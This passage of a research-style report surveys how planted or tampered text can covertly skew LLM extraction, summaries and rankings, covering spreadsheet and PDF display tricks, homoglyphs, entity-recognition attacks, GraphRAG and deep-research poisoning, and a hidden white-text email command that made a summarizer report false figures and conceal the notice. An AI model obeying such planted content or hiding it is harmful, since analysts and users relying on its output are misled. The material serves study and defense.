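| Find the relevant words | "S. Yershov", "Kirovsk" and "04/07" | "Kirovsk" is missing |
| Assign a type | Kirovsk is a place | Kirovsk is a company |
| Normalize the value | 2026-07-04 | 2026-04-07 |
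| Resolve it to a known entity | Sergei Ershov, a manager at the front company | Stepan Yershov, a schoolteacher |

Small error rates add up. If each of five steps is right 98 percent of the time and errors are independent, a field is right about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵). All three fields in a record are then right only about 74 percent of the time.

An adversary can encourage these errors without lying, by writing dates only in numbers, varying the spelling of names and never mentioning the region. Many honest people also write this way, and it makes it harder for the model to identify the right dates, people and places.

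### How one wrong field spreads

Suppose a customs record shows that the crates left the factory on June 20, and that sanctions have banned such sales since May 1. With the correct delivery date, the analyst's timeline shows the crates arriving two weeks after they left, in breach of the sanctions. With the wrong date, it shows them arriving 74 days before they left. The analyst might notice the mistake, or might infer that there was an earlier, legal shipment. Without the customs record, the wrong date would not look odd.

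A wrong identity can do more damage, because analysts look for indirect connections in link charts, which show people, companies and places as points and their relationships as lines. Suppose two documents connect Ershov to the front company, and two others connect Yershov to the shipyard. The chart shows a path from the front company to the shipyard only if the database treats the two spellings as one person. Otherwise the path is missing, even though every name in the database matches its source exactly.

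The opposite mistake connects the schoolteacher to the shipyard. The next report that mentions a Yershov may then seem to be about the teacher too, because the database already has a teacher of that name with shipyard contacts. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) mentions similar errors outside intelligence, in which major credit reporting agencies marked people's files as criminal because their names resembled those of people under government sanctions.

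### Files that display one thing and contain another

An analyst and a model often read the same file through different software. Excel shows the analyst a formatted sheet, while a text extractor pulls out the words and numbers for the model. Li (2026) tested ten widely used extractors on Office files in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*. Each one either dropped something a person would see or included something a person would not. Six of the seven that read spreadsheets returned the number stored in a cell without its display format. A cell can store 1,000,000 but display $1,000, because accountants often show figures in thousands.

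Li then designed five attacks that contained no instructions and tried each one ten times on eight products as they worked in October 2026. Four of the products were chat assistants and four were coding agents, which can run their own tools to inspect a file.

| What a person sees | What the model reads | Trials in which it misled the product |
|---|---|---|
| A total of $1,000 | A total of 1,000,000 | 88% |
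| No mention of a security certificate | A false claim to have one | 65% |
| "Authorized" | "Unauthorized" | 61% |
| A pressure limit in the footer | No pressure limit | 58% |
| A contractor owes a duty to a client | The client owes it to the contractor | 50% |

The attacks succeeded in 64 percent of 400 trials. Li used only a few documents per attack, so that rate is a poor estimate of how often tampered files in general would succeed. No product resisted all five attacks. The first attack, which is the closest to a wrong database field, misled seven of the eight products in at least nine of ten trials. Li also lists date formats among the display rules that an attacker could exploit, but the tests changed amounts, not dates.

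A better model doesn't solve the problem. When Li gave only the extracted text to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, all three gave the wrong answer in every trial of the four attacks tested this way. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items and found that they matched, because the extractor had also ignored the format of the items' cells. An analyst who checked one extracted field against another would be misled in the same way.

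How a product reads files matters more. Google's chat assistant was wrong in all 50 trials, but its coding agent was wrong in 22 percent of trials, because it often unpacked the file and inspected the parts. In the document application Notion, one of the four models tested also looked at an image of each page, and none of the attacks misled it.

Files that nobody has tampered with can cause the same errors. In a sample of 917 real spreadsheets, 7 percent had a displayed value that differed materially from the stored one. More than half of 1,000 real Word documents had text in a footer, which some extractors drop. A tampered file therefore doesn't stand out just because it has these features.

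PDFs can also display one thing and give an extractor another. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to do this. They tested seven commercial services, and each was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the methods. In 1,260 control runs on the same documents without the tampering, the false content never appeared.

The test closest to field extraction changed a short value, such as a reference code on a form. It covered 23 methods on each of the seven services, or 161 combinations. In 100 of these combinations, the false value appeared at least once in ten attempts, and in 96 it appeared at least eight times. An attacker couldn't always choose the value, though, because some methods produced garbled characters or put visible words in the wrong order. Wrong order can still cause harm. For example, an extractor that reads a two-column table down instead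 of across may pair one supplier with another supplier's delivery date.

A system that resists manipulation in short test files may still be vulnerable in longer ones. Gemini's web version resisted all 25 methods in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, but was vulnerable to 21 of them at 120 pages. Liu and Ming think it probably reads images of the pages in shorter documents and switches to extracted text in longer ones. Users receive no notice of the change.

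This applies mainly to leaked files, email attachments and documents copied from computers. A service that scans paper, or collects social media posts as plain text, would avoid most of these problems. An adversary also has to put the tampered file where the service will collect it, but doesn't need to know which extractor the service uses. Li attacked all eight products without knowing this.

### Forcepoint's email test

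In a 2026 test, the security company Forcepoint changed an amount and a date in a model's output by hiding a command in an email. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes two emails between which the recipient would see almost no difference. One contained 472 extra characters of white text in font size zero, with instructions for the summarizer to use different facts and not to mention the hidden notice.

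All ten summaries of the tampered email gave the false amount of 46,200 euros, more than five times the real one, and a false date in September. They omitted the real deadline of August 21. None mentioned the notice or any conflict between the two versions. All ten summaries of the clean email were correct on these points.

This was hijacking, and only the output was covert, so the test provides little evidence about whether text without commands can change a figure. Li's spreadsheets provide better evidence.

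Gibney acknowledges other limits of the test, which used one email and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with none of the recommended safeguards. The randomness setting was zero, so repeating the test ten times added little to the first result. The test also does not show that criminals or spies commonly use this method. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs a project on the security of generative AI, told ReversingLabs that he had not seen evidence of it becoming a routine, large-scale email attack.

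### Look-alike and invisible characters

Plain text can also contain differences that people can't see. Computers store each character as a number, and the Latin letter "o" has a different number from the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. If someone types the Cyrillic letter in "Yershov", a database that requires exact matches will treat it as a new name. This can happen even when the model reads the name correctly, if it copies the characters unchanged.

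The Unicode standard, which assigns the numbers, has rules for treating some characters as equivalent. *Data interference* (2025) explains the two main kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" stored whole or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence covers characters that share an abstract meaning but may look or behave differently. Latin and Cyrillic look-alikes are not equivalent in either sense, so standard normalization leaves them unchanged.

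Look-alike characters can also affect the model itself, because they change how it splits text into tokens. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which replacing 10 percent of the characters changed the tokens 70 percent of the time. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models still often work out which character a look-alike stands for, but that most of them failed to recognize one form of the digit 7 that people can read easily. A model that misreads a 7 could get a date or an invoice number wrong.

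These works are about authorship and exam questions, so they are only indirect evidence about extraction. A fairly simple fix is to remove invisible characters and convert suspicious ones to standard forms before analysis, as *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) does. The conversion is harder for an agency that collects Russian and English text together, because most of its Cyrillic letters are genuine. It would have to look for words that mix the two alphabets instead of converting every Cyrillic letter.

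### Earlier attacks on name recognizers

Before large language models, programs usually extracted names with a dedicated recognizer, a smaller model that labels each word as belonging to a person, place, organization or other type of entity, or to none. Many were based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers found several ways to make these recognizers fail.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, replaced each name with a less familiar one of the same kind, such as one large city with another, and replaced some of the surrounding words. They scored recognizers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a recognizer finds most of the names and makes few false identifications. The best recognizer fell from 92.4 to 58.5. Replacing only the names lowered its score to 63.4, while replacing only the surrounding words lowered it to 87.2. The recognizers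 seemed to have memorized familiar names instead of using the context. Many of the new errors were mistakes about type, such as confusing countries and cities with other kinds of places.

In *Breaking BERT*, Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021) replaced words around names with synonyms, choosing the changes by checking how the model responded. The model then got between 20 and 45 percent of the names completely wrong, depending on the model and the type of text. For the original BERT on general text, one changed word was enough in more than three quarters of the successful attacks. In one example, changing "bought" to "purchased" made the model recognize only "China" in "Republic of China". The Republic of China is Taiwan's official name, so a database would have recorded the wrong government.

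Replacing the name itself fooled the models for 90 to 99 percent of names. This figure overstates the risk, because the attacker could try up to 50 replacements and needed only one to work. The synonym attack also depended on access to the model's scores. When Dirkson and colleagues stopped using the scores to decide which words to change first, the success rate on news text fell from 37 to about 10 percent. A foreign service that couldn't see any scores would probably succeed even less often.

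Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, looked for the words that most help a recognizer classify a name. The word "rackets", for example, suggests that "Wilson" is a company. Changing five words in a sentence lowered BERT's F1 by roughly 10 to 20 percent. The attack had less effect on short, messy social media posts, probably because the recognizer relied less on context there.

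The most efficient attack, described in *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* (Yang, Wu and Zhao, 2023), copied the first or last word of a name and inserted it elsewhere in the same sentence. Recognizers rely heavily on the words at the edges of a name, so the extra word can cause errors. In one example, adding a second "Fischer" stopped the model from recognizing "Paul Fischer" as a person.

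Yang and colleagues give a headline success rate of 70 to 90 percent, but their detailed results range from 55 to 73 percent for English and from 85 to 93 percent for Chinese. They counted two kinds of success: the extra word changes the label of something else in the sentence, or the original name affects only the label of the extra word. Only the first kind would damage an existing record, and on the main English test, only 15 to 22 percent of names could cause it.

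### Which of these weaknesses do language models share?

Large language models still have trouble with unfamiliar names. Pham and colleagues collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, disease, mineral or bacterium. They put the names into short passages that could describe either a person or a thing, and asked 12 language models, including GPT-5, to find the people. The models found 20 to 40 percent fewer of these names than of common American first names. Newer models generally did better, but even the strongest missed up to 20 percent on average.

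The surname Adomite is one letter away from the name of the mineral adamite. When a sentence mentioned finding "traces of" Adomite at a work site, popular models classified the name as a substance, even though the next sentence called Adomite "the culprit". An intelligence database with that error would leave the person off its link chart.

Pham and colleagues studied natural ambiguity, using passages chosen to be confusing. Most reports give more context, so the error rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But an adversary can choose an alias or company name that a model is likely to misread, and can write the surrounding text to encourage the mistake. A small comparison, *Is 'Hope' a person or an idea?* (2025), found that language models were promising on ambiguous names, while older tools remained competitive at routine labeling.

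The synonym and extra-word attacks are less certain to work on language models. Their developers tested them on recognizers that label each word separately, whereas a language model reads the whole passage and then writes out the fields, so those success rates can't be applied to an agency's language model. Pham and colleagues' results also don't show how often a model would choose the wrong Kirovsk or read 04/07 as April.

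### Corrupting a graph built from text

Attackers can also target entity resolution, and researchers have tested some of these attacks on GraphRAG. This type of system uses a language model to turn a document collection into a knowledge graph, much like an analyst's link chart. The model extracts entities and relationships from each piece of text, and the system merges them into one graph. It then groups closely connected entities, summarizes each group and answers questions from the summaries.

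Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, attacked the merging step. They replaced pronouns with vague phrases, changed the form of some names and made other small edits that kept each sentence readable. The system then failed to link different mentions of the same person or thing, and split one entity into several. The same thing happens on a smaller scale to Ershov and Yershov in the invented report. Changing 60 words out of 134,072 lowered the accuracy of the system's answers from 95 to 50 percent.

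A second attack aimed to change the answers to particular questions, and succeeded 93.1 percent of the time after changing 48 of 94,496 words. It is weaker evidence of extraction errors, because a language model rewrote facts or tone in chosen passages that many answers depend on. If the attacker puts a false date in a passage and the system records that date, the extraction has worked correctly.

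Both attacks work only if the adversary can edit text the target already trusts, such as a Wikipedia page. An adversary normally can't edit an intercepted invoice or another agency's report. But people under surveillance write many of the documents that mention them, and they can use vague references and varied spellings as they write.

Planting new documents is more realistic, and graphs offer some protection against it. *KEPo* (2026) reports that ordinary poisoning attacks lose up to 80 percent of their success against GraphRAG, and attributes this to the extraction step. According to *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), genuine information in the collection helps neutralize false information as the system builds the graph. Both papers also present attacks designed for graphs, and the one in *GraphRAG under Fire* adds false relationships. The protection probably also depends on how much genuine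 text covers a subject. Thousands of documents may mention a famous company, but the freight agent's report could be the only one that says where the crates are going.

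## Can planted text change what a summary stresses?

Planted text can add an invented name, a false conclusion or a slant to a summary, and one short document is often enough. There is much less evidence on whether it can make a summary play down something true, because most researchers have counted only what the planted text adds.

### How a summary divides its space

A model that condenses ten documents into 200 words won't necessarily give each document 20 words. A document's share can depend on whether the search returns it, where it sits in the model's input, how often other documents make the same point, and how it words its claims. An adversary may be able to influence all of these.

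*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) measures emphasis in summaries of product reviews by having human judges check what share of the reviews' distinct positive opinions each summary mentions, and what share of the negative ones. A summary that covers 80 percent of the negative opinions and 50 percent of the positive ones leans negative.

The same method would work in the shipyard example. Suppose the documents about the front company contain five points that link it to the supplier and four that make it look like an ordinary trader, and the company then plants a press release that repeats those four.

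| | Incriminating points covered | Harmless points covered | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary without the press release | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 30 points toward suspicion |
| Summary with the press release | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 35 points toward innocence |

Every sentence in both summaries could be accurate. An analyst who checked each one against its source would find no errors.

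### Position in the input

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested whether document order affects a summary. Ma collected 40 sets of three news articles about abortion: one supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set six times, once for every possible order.

Ma then measured how similar each overview was to each article. Articles scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher on similarity in meaning when placed first than when placed second or third, and position explained 4 to 7 percent of the variation in these scores. Position had no significant effect on two other measures, one based on shared wording and one on factual support. The first article therefore had a slight advantage, but the scores don't measure which facts gained or lost space.

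Position also matters within a single long document. *ARC* (2025) found that summaries covered arguments near the beginning and end better than those in the middle. The pattern was strong in long legal cases but weak in the other collection tested.

The largest recent models seem less sensitive to position, at least when they answer questions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with the document containing the answer at different places in the input. For large models such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, performance varied by no more than 5 points in most languages. Arabic was an exception, which could matter to a service such as Unit 8200. Many small models still had a strong position bias.

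### Repetition and the standing of the source

Repeating a claim can outweigh source credibility. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, places and organizations. Each table named its source, and the model had to choose between the two versions of a fact. The models generally chose information from government agencies over information from newspapers, and information from newspapers over information from individuals and social media users.

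When the researchers included a social media user's table twice, all 13 models switched from preferring the government's version to preferring the user's. The repetition added no new source, but it shifted the average preference by about 30 percentage points. When two different users supported the claim in a single table, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's version. An extra copy influenced the models much more than an extra source did, which is almost the opposite of how an analyst should treat corroboration.

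In this test, the models had to choose between two equally plausible facts and didn't write summaries. The effect also varies by model. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) found that repeating evidence made GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 less likely to stick to an answer from their training, but made little difference to ChatGPT or Llama 2.

### What makes evidence convincing

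Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected questions on which real websites disagree, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage that supported yes and one that supported no, in both orders, and asked for an answer. They scored each passage by its win rate:

win rate = times the model's answer agreed with the passage / times the passage was compared with an opposing one

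They then edited the passages to see what changed the win rate. Making a passage more obviously relevant to the question raised its win rate substantially, even when the only edit was an added opening line stating its topic. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the passage sound more confident, had little effect or lowered the win rate, although people often treat these features as signs of credibility.

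Harold Triedman and Tingwei Zhang, two of the researchers behind the deep-research experiments, describe similar behavior in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Triedman said that a snippet of 11 to 15 words can have an especially strong influence on a model if it closely resembles the query. Zhang said that models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website almost the same.

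Zhang's statement probably goes too far. Schuster and colleagues' results are evidence against it, and so are those of Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026). In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, they presented the same false conclusions in different formats and counted how often a research program's final report endorsed them. The rate was 61 percent for research papers, 53 percent for blog posts, 44 percent for news articles and 37.5 percent for social media posts. Attributing the papers to obscure publishers instead of prestigious institutions lowered the rate from 61 to 46 percent. On Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, the same change lowered it from 54 to 8 percent.

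Presentation therefore seems to matter more in these newer systems than Wan and colleagues found with models from 2023. The two tests are not directly comparable, though, because Wan and colleagues asked for a yes or no, while Zhu and colleagues judged whole reports. The social media posts were also shorter and less detailed than the papers, so format alone may not explain the gap.

### Thirteen words on a page the program already reads

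Zhang and colleagues followed planted text from a web page to a finished report. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel an internet contract. Three open research programs, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered the questions using Google search results and GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers first ran the programs without interference and recorded which pages they retrieved. Between 17 and 23 percent of the web addresses were on sites where users supply the content. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions on a topic comparing two vacuum cleaners.

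For each program and topic, Zhang and colleagues then chose the user-generated page that had come up most often. They left the live page unchanged and used software to intercept the search results. Whenever the page appeared, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented product, service or place to the page's snippet, the short extract that a search engine displays.

Besides exposure (whether the search returned the altered page), they recorded whether the report cited that page and whether it mentioned the invented entity.

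| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention, counting only runs with exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

For Co-STORM, the chance of a mention works out as:

0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307

Out of 1,000 Co-STORM reports, about 606 would have the altered page among their sources. All 606 would cite it, but only about 307 would name the invented entity. Counting citations would therefore make the attack look about twice as successful as it was. The paper's abstract describes the range of 38 to 51 percent as a citation rate, but in the detailed results it is the share of reports with the altered page among their sources that mention the entity.

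The exposure figures are probably close to the best case for an attacker, because the researchers chose each page from the program's own search records. A real attacker would have to predict the page from ordinary searches. In a later test on Co-STORM, with a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, exposure was only 21.5 percent, and the report recommended the invented compound in 10 percent of all runs. When the planted text reached the program, the report mentioned the compound 46.5 percent of the time, not much less often than before.

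### Why some topics and programs were harder to influence

In runs where the system was exposed to the planted text, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 67 percent of Co-STORM's reports, 100 percent of STORM's and 45 percent of OmniThink's. For an invented cryptocurrency, the rates were 30, 0 and 22 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a new roadside service fits easily into a discussion of alternatives to a well-known one, while models may be more likely to treat an unknown currency as dubious.

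The form of the question may also matter, since a choice between two named products leaves little room for a third. When users asked which of two vacuum cleaners was better, an invented third product appeared in only 14 percent of Co-STORM's reports and 18 percent of STORM's, again counting only runs exposed to the planted text. But most topics had only 11 questions, so a few reports could change these rates a lot.

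Slightly longer planted sentences were usually more effective. On the topic of canceling an internet contract, Co-STORM mentioned the invented service in 15 percent of exposed runs when the planted text was about eight words long, 72 percent when it was 13 words, and all of them when it was about 21 words. But in the main experiment, the rate was only 41 percent for the same topic with text of about 13 words. The exact wording, or chance differences between runs, may therefore matter as much as a few extra words.

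OmniThink was the hardest to influence because it filters text after the search. It divides what it retrieves into pieces of about 1,000 characters, measures how similar each piece is to the section it is writing, and uses only the three closest. Co-STORM, by contrast, adds every retrieved snippet to its notes. Longer planted text didn't reliably work better on OmniThink, since the extra words have no effect unless the program selects the piece that contains them.

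Snippets are about 25 words long, so 13 added words make up a third of the result. To test longer sources, Zhang and colleagues gave the programs full Reddit threads, typically around 1,000 words, and planted about 130 words at the end of up to three threads per topic. The planted text made up 0.5 to 3.9 percent of everything the program retrieved.

Zhang and colleagues compare these results with the test that altered one snippet and conclude that the longer text diluted the attack only modestly. The fairer comparison is with a version of the snippet test that also altered up to three pages.

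| Mentions in runs with exposure, three pages targeted | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 13 words in each snippet | 61.9% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
| About 130 words at the end of each thread | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |

In this comparison, the rates fell by 9 to 12 percentage points even though the planted text was ten times longer. They were still high for text that made up such a small share of the material.

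All these figures measure whether a name appeared in a report, so a passing mention counts the same as a recommendation in the opening paragraph. In one published example, OmniThink's report on Mexican restaurants in Austin led with the invented restaurant, while the report without planted text led with real ones. That is a change of emphasis, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often it happened or what the invented entity displaced.

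### From a planted name to a false conclusion

Zhu and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a report only if it presented the planted false conclusion as its own. Mentions, quotations and rebuttals did not count. They ran 100 research tasks through two open programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. The planted documents contained false evidence but no commands.

Without planted documents, none of the reports reached the false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7 percent did. The average was 61 percent with three documents and 58.3 percent with five. Repetition had more effect on Gemini Deep Research, whose rate rose from 27 percent with one document to 54 percent with three.

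The starting figure of zero is less impressive than it looks, because at least some of the false conclusions concerned things that don't exist, such as a new feature in a chemistry program. A research program would be very unlikely to make up the same feature on its own. People also rarely deny the existence of something nobody has heard of, so the programs may have found little evidence in genuine sources against the planted claim. An analyst's sources would more often contain direct evidence on both sides.

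Exposure was also much higher than on the open web, because Zhu and colleagues put the documents directly into the pool that the programs searched. With DeerFlow and the model DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the search returned a planted document in 96 percent of tasks, and 67.7 percent of the reports from those tasks endorsed the planted conclusion, for an overall rate of 65 percent. If exposure had been 60.6 percent, as it was with Co-STORM, the overall rate would have been 41 percent at the same rate of endorsement.

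The position of the planted documents in a list of search results made almost no difference. The average rate was 66.2 percent when they came first and 64.5 percent when they came last. By contrast, Puerto and colleagues found that moving a product to the front of a model's input raised its rank by almost three places. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the programs rely more on a result's relevance than on its position.

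Timing mattered far more. The false conclusion appeared in 40.5 percent of reports when the planted documents arrived with the first search and in 85.5 percent when they arrived just before the program wrote its report. Early evidence may get lost in later notes or be contradicted, while late evidence goes almost directly into the report. A triage system that adds the newest intercepts just before writing a daily summary could have the same weakness.

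The research programs failed even though the three models running them had each classified every planted document as misleading in a separate check before the experiment. That check used five models with access to web search, and the other two also classified every document as misleading.

### Slant across many questions

An adversary may want to shape the overall impression more than any one claim. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiscourseFlip*, tested an attack that influences answers to many related questions. For example, to change what a system conveys about a possible AI stock bubble, the attacker would also try to influence its answers about Microsoft's shares or the dot-com crash. Each answer may look reasonable on its own.

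Gong and colleagues scored the stance of each answer from 0 to 2, with opposing views at the two ends. The attacker tries to minimize the average distance from the desired stance:

average distance = sum of |score of answer − desired score| / number of questions

The attack needed about seven planted documents for every 100 questions. In a user study, 51 percent of participants moved toward the attacker's position after reading the answers. In earlier work, *FlippedRAG* (2025) also found that manipulated answers significantly shifted readers' opinions on three controversial topics, and *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) found shifts among 54 college students on vegetarianism and space colonization. Intelligence analysts might read more carefully, but they would have the same difficulty if every answer they received leaned the same way.

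The front company could use this approach without mentioning the shipyard. It could plant articles about the regional machine-tool trade, customs delays and charitable work by local exporters. A summary of each subject would then make the company's business seem a little more routine.

These studies are the best evidence that planted text can change the slant of a system's output. But they measured answers to questions on controversial topics, where a model has to weigh opinions. A summary of intercepts mostly reports events, and the studies did not measure how much planted text would slant one.

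### Framing and omission

Models change the framing of their sources when they summarize, even when nobody is trying to influence the summary. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared the framing of news interviews and product reviews with that of their summaries. Most of the models it tested changed the framing in 14.5 to 16 percent of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5 percent. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

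*Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) gives an example of how a summary can add a judgment. A person summarized a news article by saying that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article described a growing scandal.

These changes make a small effect from an attack hard to measure. Suppose 15 of 100 summaries change the framing without planted text, and 20 do so with it. The difference of five could easily be chance. A researcher would need many more summaries, or a larger effect, to show that the planted text was responsible.

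*Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) comes closer to an attack on emphasis. The researchers trained a model to rewrite search snippets so that an AI overview would select them over others. They concluded that a snippet's advantage depended on the snippets it competed with. Text that gets space in a summary of one batch of documents may therefore not get it in another, if the competing documents better match what the model tends to select. An adversary who doesn't know what else the agency has collected would find this hard to predict.

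Omission has received less direct testing. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a method for identifying summarizers that someone has corrupted through their training data. The method makes small changes to a document's first three sentences, such as replacing words with synonyms, and measures how often a summarizer then leaves those sentences out. Planting a document that makes an ordinary model leave out facts from someone else's document is a different problem.

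Both kinds of change could also start in conversation. Evron and Schneier (2025) argue in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* that people in a meeting can phrase their remarks so that an AI notetaker's summary gives those remarks more weight. They do not report a measured effect. People who expect someone to intercept their calls could try the same thing by discussing a charity dinner in the language of decisions and deadlines and mentioning the crates only in passing.

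## Why are these shifts harder to detect than hijacking?

Covert shifts are harder to detect than hijacking because the text that causes them can look like honest writing, and nobody has a correct ranking to compare the result with. Hijacking relies on a command, which a filter can search for and a person can recognize. But detectors for commands often fail on unfamiliar material, and some covert text is easy to catch, so the difference is smaller than it may seem.

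### How well commands work on rankers

*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the two commands used in most of these tests. One tells the model to look for a marker instead of ranking, and the other redefines relevance in favor of the marked passage. The researchers first recorded which passage a model preferred, then added a command to a passage it had not chosen. The attack succeeded if the model then ranked that passage first.

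Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 4,096 trials per condition and mostly got similar results. The table shows their percentage success rates for the command that redefines relevance.

| Model | Choosing between two passages | Choosing the best of four | Ordering a list of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.4 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
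| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 90.5 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0 | 83.8 | 37.9 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 3.0 | 5.3 | No valid lists |

Larger models generally carried out the commands more often, probably because they are better at following instructions. Flan-T5 is the exception in the table. Its two models did so only about 3 percent of the time, averaged over both commands, when choosing from two or four passages. Yin and colleagues think the rate is low because part of the model reads the whole input in both directions, so a command at the end has less influence.

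A model's resistance to commands is weak evidence of its resistance to covert text. MonoT5 is in the same model family as Flan-T5, yet simply repeating the query often fooled it.

In a fuller test, Yin and colleagues added a command to every irrelevant passage among a hundred candidates. Average nDCG@10 fell from 0.66 to 0.29, below the 0.51 that a word-matching search achieved without a language model. They concede that a real attacker could rarely identify or edit all of those passages.

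Covert text is less likely to be discovered than commands, but it is usually much less effective. Even tree search, the strongest method in GEO-BENCH, moved only about a quarter of its targets into first place, although GEO-BENCH's longer lists and different rankers make the comparison inexact.

### What a command leaves behind

A hijacking command sometimes breaks the model's output. When Yin and colleagues told models to look for the marker instead of ranking, 29 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's answers and 15 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's were not valid lists. A program that counts malformed answers would detect this quickly. But with the command that redefines relevance, only 1 percent of Llama's lists and almost none of GPT-4.1-mini's were invalid. Forcepoint's hidden email command also produced ten normal-looking summaries. Checking the output is therefore an unreliable way to detect hijacking.

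The input is a better place to look for manipulation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for planted commands in more than 1.2 billion web pages. Running a trained detector on that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers compiled 3,963 telltale phrases, searched for them and checked every match by hand. This works because commands to a language model have a limited vocabulary, and a person who reads a match can usually tell whether it is a planted command.

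Trained detectors can also do well. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that a small model built to find commands in web pages had an F1 score of 98.3 out of 100. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) withheld pages partly based on how much they read like instructions. The filter cut a language model's exposure to planted commands by about 83 percent and wrongly withheld only about 0.6 percent of clean pages. The test commands were of new types, but the researchers had built them using methods already seen during development, so the result may be optimistic.

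### The same wrong outcome, with and without an order

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers built 90 cases in which an AI agent does a routine job and reads text from someone with a stake in the result. In one case, a buyer wants a refund of $1,074.99, but the marketplace's record allows only $899.99. The researchers kept the job, the source and the wrong outcome the same and changed only the argument in the planted text. One version is a direct request for the larger refund. Another is a claim that the displayed amount leaves out a repair allowance, and a third is a statement that the larger amount is the authorized one.

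Five language models then did the jobs with a defense that looks for planted instructions and removes them. Text that asked for the attacker's outcome succeeded 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for text that reinterpreted a figure and 12.1 percent for false statements about the current situation.

False statements also worked better than requests without the defense, so detection explains only part of the gap between them. Reinterpretations did not work better than requests without the defense, so they are stronger evidence about detection. The comparison still doesn't cleanly test commands against other text, because the researchers sorted attacks by the belief they targeted, not by grammar, and a reinterpretation can be phrased as an instruction.

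Zhang, Bertran and colleagues conclude that neither wording nor relevance to the task can distinguish an attack from legitimate evidence. They propose asking whether the source has the authority to settle the question. For example, a buyer can explain why they want a refund but can't decide how much the marketplace allows. This rule suits their cases because each request specifies which record settles the question.

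Triage rarely has such a record. The supplier in the shipyard example is the natural authority on its own invoice, so if it writes a false delivery date, the rule classifies the date as ordinary misinformation, which only independent evidence would expose.

### Honest authors write the same way

Nestaas and colleagues argued that manipulation and honest promotion can use the same words. Nimase and colleagues tested the simplest way to tell them apart, a list of 24 words and 54 phrases typical of promotion, such as "best" and "top choice". The list flagged 74 percent of the rewrites that combined several styles (content improvement), but only 19 percent of those that added statistics.

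It also flagged an average of 6 percent of the unedited descriptions, and 20 percent in the one dataset that included news, debate articles and web pages. That dataset is the closest to what an intelligence service collects, and journalists can write about the best shipyard in a region without trying to influence a ranking model.

Asking a language model to judge does not clearly improve detection. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) gave web pages to three language models and asked which had been optimized for AI search. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' F1 scores were between 0.770 and 0.776. A detector that flags every page would score 0.770, because 63 percent of the test pages were optimized. F1 slightly understates the performance of the two larger models, which classified about 75 percent of the pages correctly.

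A detector that the researchers trained for the purpose did much better, but several existing ones seemed to rely on signs of AI writing. The existing detector with the highest overall score, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, had false-positive rates that differed by 56 percentage points between honest AI-written pages and honest human-written ones. Such a detector becomes less useful as more honest firms and officials draft their texts with a language model. It would also tend to miss manipulation written by a person.

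### Nobody has the correct ranking

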